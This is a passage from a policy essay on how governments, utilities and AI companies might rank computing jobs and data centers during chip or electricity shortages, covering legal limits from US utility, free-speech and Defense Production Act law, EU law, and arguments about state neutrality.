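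Officials can deal with fewer users by copying the Controlled Materials Plan. They could give a health agency, a science agency and the military fixed blocks of chip-hours, let each divide its own block, and leave the rest to the market. A company could do the same within its cluster by giving each team a limited number of urgent chip-hours a month. A team that marked everything urgent would use up its allowance in a few days. But no agency could represent all the private businesses that rent chips, so this method would work better for reserving a share of chip-hours than for ranking every user in the market.

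The gas list suggests a way to rank computing jobs when officials can't see what they are for. Regulators could ask whether a job can pause, move to another region or run on a smaller model, and whether a site could use batteries. Engineers can test these things, and a customer can't change the answers by labelling an advertising job as medical. As with the oil burners, regulators could count a site as able to use batteries whether or not it had bought any. However, this ranking would treat cancer research and advertising alike if both could wait.

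Duration may be the hardest condition to meet in a chip shortage. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months from announcement to full operation, and by then metal was no longer very scarce. A plan for AI chips that took as long to set up could also arrive after the worst of the shortage had passed.

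## Who should decide the ranking?

AI companies and their customers know the most about what AI jobs are for, but they are the least accountable to the public. Legislatures are accountable to voters but know almost nothing about individual jobs. A government that wants a ranking must therefore either trust people with a stake in the result or use only rules that outsiders can apply.

### Seven possible deciders

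| Decider | What it knows | Whom it answers to | How fast it can act | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters' concerns, broad sectors | Voters | Months to years | Donors, large employers |
| Utility regulator | Sites, costs, contracts | Courts, and politicians or voters | Months | Utilities, large customers |
| Grid operator | Power draw at each large site | Regulators, member companies | Minutes for a cut, a year or more for a new rule | Owners of plants and lines |
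| Expert panel | Merits of projects in its own field | Whoever appoints it | Days to months | Its own profession |
| Citizens' assembly | What ordinary people find fair after study | Nobody directly | Months | Whoever picks the question and the witnesses |
| AI company | Customers, requests, its own plans | Shareholders, customers, courts | Seconds | Its biggest customers |
| Buyers in a market | What each task is worth to them | Their own owners | Seconds | The richest buyers |

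Regulators are the usual choice for electricity, but politicians and technology companies put pressure on them. Elected officials have often praised a project before the regulator reviews it, and companies warn that they may build in another state, according to Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). Voters can replace regulators in states that elect them. In November 2025, Georgians voted out two of their five utility commissioners after a campaign largely about power bills.

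Expert panels work best within one field, but Oregon tried a much wider ranking in health care. In 1990 a state commission ranked more than a thousand treatments using a formula that compared benefit with cost. David Hadorn's *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991) describes how the first list put dental caps above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. Cheap treatments with small benefits had risen to the top. The commission then sorted treatments into broad categories and moved some by hand. Legislators could decide how far down the list the state would pay, but they could not change the order.

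A similar split might suit AI, with a panel ranking kinds of work and a legislature deciding how much capacity to protect. The panel would need permission to overrule its own formula. It would also need legal advice. Federal officials rejected Oregon's plan in 1992 because they thought it might discriminate against disabled people, and the state had to revise it.

A citizens' assembly can show what people value once they have studied a problem, but officials may ignore it. NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service should fund, used to consult a council of 30 members of the public. In 2006 most members wanted NICE to give extra weight to rescuing people in immediate danger of death. NICE declined, because the money would have to come from other patients' care.

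Leaving the decision to buyers avoids these disputes, but buyers don't always respond to prices as theory predicts. In E&E News' *New rules could make data centers grid assets*, a federal energy official says price signals "clearly are not enough" to bring investment in demand response.

### A proposal to split the decision

*Allocating Electricity*, by law professors Klass and Owen (*George Washington Law Review*, February 2026), makes the fullest recent argument about who should decide. US utilities must serve every customer in their territory, so they normally connect a large new customer only when they can supply it at all times. Klass and Owen propose letting large new customers connect sooner if they accept cuts to their supply, while households and small businesses keep the existing guarantee of service.

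State legislators and regulators would set the policy, utilities would write detailed rules for the regulators to approve, and the companies could trade their places in the order of cuts, so that each does the part it knows best. A utility would cut power to customers according to their contracts, starting with the newest customers among those with the same contract.

Suppose three 200-megawatt data centers connect in 2027, 2028 and 2029 on the same terms, and the grid is 300 megawatts short. The utility cuts all 200 megawatts at the newest site and 100 at the next. If a cut costs the newest site $5,000 per megawatt-hour and the oldest only $2,000, the newest can pay the oldest $3,500 per megawatt-hour to be cut in its place, which leaves each of them $1,500 per megawatt-hour better off.

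Klass and Owen considered ranking large customers by social value and rejected the idea. They think protecting households already captures the most important social judgment. That leaves a choice among big companies, and they expect disputes over which data processing matters most to take more effort than the result is worth. They concede that always cutting cryptocurrency first has some appeal.

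They also warn that sparing whoever stands to suffer most would discourage companies from preparing, much like rewarding a factory in the 1970s for having no oil burner. Under their own rule, developers would rush to build to gain seniority, which is a milder incentive problem.

Trading may also work poorly. The article draws on water law in the American West, where older rights come first and owners can sell them. Even in the active markets of California, Texas and Arizona, only 2 to 4 percent of the water used is traded. Klass and Owen expect electricity to do better because the grid can move power much more easily than canals can move water. But companies would still base their trades on their own costs, so harm and benefit to other people would not affect whose power gets cut.

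Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Klass and Owen's article, but other work bears on it. In *If only data centers would participate in demand response*, Mytton attacks the Duke study they rely on, calling such research "completely disconnected from commercial realities". Google has since signed contracts that weaken that objection. Wiseman and McHale (2026) argue in another law review article that the institutions responsible for electricity standards are adapting too slowly. This is a problem for Klass and Owen's plan, which depends on many of the same institutions.

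Winston Yau objects that most plans for data centers take the growth in demand as given. His objection applies to this proposal too, because the public would decide whom to protect from blackouts but not what data centers are for.

### Reasons that would stand up in court

A utility can treat customers differently only if it has a good reason. US federal law forbids "undue" preferences in wholesale power and transmission, and most states have similar rules for retail service. The usual justification is cost. According to *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (McHale and Wiseman, 2026), utilities may set different terms for classes of customers that cause different costs. Indiana Michigan Power, for example, has special terms for customers that contract for at least 70 megawatts at one site or 150 megawatts in total.

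Officials can justify ranking a data center below a bakery by the strain it puts on the grid. But two identical data centers put the same strain on the grid, even if one rents its chips to drug companies and the other to advertisers. To rank one above the other by what they compute, officials would need another reason, such as danger to life or the ability to pause. The federal gas ranking of the 1970s relied largely on a reason of this kind, whether users could burn another fuel.

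Regulators also need legal authority to consider social value. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the phrase "public interest" in a regulatory law is "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare". In the federal power and gas laws, the phrase refers mainly to plentiful supply at reasonable prices. FERC would therefore probably need a new law before it could rank medical computing above advertising. A state legislature could give its own regulator that power over retail service.

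European Union law also bans discrimination but divides decision-making power differently. The 2019 Electricity Directive requires grid companies to give access on objective terms, and EU courts allow different treatment of similar customers only if it is objectively justified, which makes old privileges vulnerable. In *VEMW* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Dutch rules that reserved capacity on cross-border lines for a former monopoly's existing contracts.

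EU governments may set general energy policy, but they can't write every detail of grid access themselves. In 2021 the same court ruled against Germany because its government had set grid fees and conditions of access that EU law leaves to an independent regulator. A developer at the bottom of Denmark's list might argue that parliament and the minister have gone beyond general policy. The Dutch ranking is safer on this point because the regulator wrote it.

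### When the output is speech

A rule that puts entertainment videos last ranks computing by the content of its output. In the United States, such a rule invites a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that singles out speech by subject must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn. Few laws pass that test. Classifying the videos as entertainment wouldn't weaken their protection, because the Court gave video games full protection in 2011.

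The government could not easily answer this objection by saying that it is rationing electricity, not speech, because the Court has rejected similar arguments about taxes on the press. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers. Four years later it struck down an Arkansas sales tax that exempted religious, professional, trade and sports magazines, because officials had to examine a magazine's content to know whether to tax it. An extra charge of $2 per chip-hour for entertainment videos would have much the same flaw.

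Supporters of ranking have a better precedent in broadcasting. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court let officials impose public duties on radio and television stations because frequencies were scarce. But the Court has refused to apply that reasoning to newspapers or the internet.

Courts have not settled how far these cases cover AI. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) recognized some choices by social media algorithms as protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends. A person who makes a political video with AI has a strong claim to protection, while a company that uses AI to plan delivery routes has hardly any.

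Officials could avoid most of the problem if they ranked jobs by how long each can wait. They could also put fraudulent messages last, since the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. But honest advertising has some protection, even in an energy shortage. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest but still struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by utilities, because the ban was broader than necessary.

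The government has much more freedom to rank tasks on chips it owns or pays for. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a federal agency consider artistic merit and standards of decency when it awarded arts grants. A public supercomputer center can therefore choose cancer research over film-making with much less legal risk than a regulator would face if it ordered a private cloud company to do so. The First Amendment doesn't stop AI companies from ranking their own customers, because it restricts only the government.

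European courts also protect expression, but they usually weigh it against other interests. A government must show that a limit on speech has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. A ranking that applied for three hours during a power emergency would be easier to defend than one that kept a video company short of chips for a year.

### Putting government orders first

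The US president can already put some computing ahead of the rest. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government place "rated" orders, which companies must fill before ordinary ones. The two ratings are DO, which comes before unrated orders, and DX, which comes before both, according to NDIA, a defense industry association. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which lets several other departments place rated orders, including Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*).

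Suppose the health department needs 10,000 GB300s for four weeks, and a cloud company has rented out every chip. The department places a DO order at the normal price. According to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, the company must accept if it normally sells that service and can meet the delivery terms. It must then reschedule unrated customers as needed. The act protects the company from damages claims that result from obeying the order. An AI company that moved customers' compute on its own initiative would have less protection.

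The agencies examined in GAO's *Defense Production Act* used this power to place more than 2.5 million ratings from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, or about 360,000 a year. Rozenshtein notes that agencies already use it for software and computing services, and he thinks it is well established that the government can move ahead of Anthropic's other customers.

The act also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities, which comes closer to ranking everyone. But presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how courts would apply it to AI. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization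 Act of 2026* (2026).

"National defense" is defined broadly here, covering energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). Vaccine research in an epidemic would probably qualify, but it is hard to see how tutoring could qualify ahead of image generation. Rated orders also don't change how unrated orders are ranked against each other.

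In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic after the company refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The dispute was over terms of use, not who got priority. Rozenshtein thinks the government could plausibly demand the existing model without those contract terms. He sees a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain it, because the act doesn't clearly let officials order a product that a company doesn't make. Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

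The government could also use the act to buy GPUs for a public cloud, as the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a policy research group, has proposed. Officials could then divide up those chips by merit without telling private companies whom to serve.

A president can use a power this broad to benefit favorites as well as the public. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries by defining defense ever more broadly. A House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August the Senate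 had no matching bill.

The act may lapse within days. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft of the stopgap funding law signed in September, extends it only to December 11, 2026. During a lapse, agencies can't place new rated contracts but may be able to place orders under existing ones, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone.

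### Should the state be neutral?

Even an honest, well-informed decision-maker might have no right to rank lawful activities by their worth. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Liberalism* (1978) that a government treats its citizens as equals only if it stays as neutral as possible about what makes a life good. On this view, officials should not rank poetry above fantasy football, or medical research above a church's video archive just because they think science is nobler.

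Neutrality still allows a good deal of ranking. People need hospitals whatever they value in life, so a neutral government can keep hospitals' power on. It can also charge spammers for wasting other people's time. Dworkin's followers could accept a small top tier for tasks that save lives and a small bottom tier for tasks that harm others. They would object to officials ranking tasks within the large middle tier, which contains most AI work.

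Those who would reserve power for public needs answer that the grid differs from an ordinary market because utilities have legal monopolies, can take private land for their lines, and recover their costs from customers who can't go elsewhere. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court held that the public may regulate private property when its owner uses it in a way that affects the whole community. Joseph Raz argues more generally in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments may promote worthwhile ways of life, because a free choice among worthless options has little value.

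The best reply in defense of neutrality is that it matters more when the supplier is a monopoly. Someone refused by one baker can usually go to another, but a company cut off from the grid may have no other supplier. Drivers on public roads make way for ambulances, but the police don't ask the other drivers whether their trips are worthwhile. Officials who can withhold electricity from work they consider trivial could also withhold it from a newspaper or an opposition party.

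The other side's best reply is that no way of sharing a shortage treats everyone alike. An auction favors the rich, and a queue favors whoever heard about the opportunity first. A government that chooses either has still decided who goes without, and it owes an explanation to the households that helped pay for the grid.

Defenders of neutrality can accept this, because their principle is more about the government's reasons than the results. Officials can hold an auction without believing that rich bidders' projects are better, and can give poorer bidders money if the result is unfair. Whether that is enough depends on how much help poorer bidders get.

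The argument from public investment is also much stronger for power than for chips. AI companies mostly buy their chips with private money, so a person could consistently want public priorities for power and a free market for chips. The argument weakens further if data centers pay all the costs they cause, as an industry executive writing in Utility Dive suggests large customers can do. The National Taxpayers Union's *Speed to Power* proposes letting private utilities serve data centers on networks with no link to the public grid. Households could not then claim a share of that electricity on the grounds that they had paid for the lines, but they could still object to the pollution or to competition for gas and turbines.
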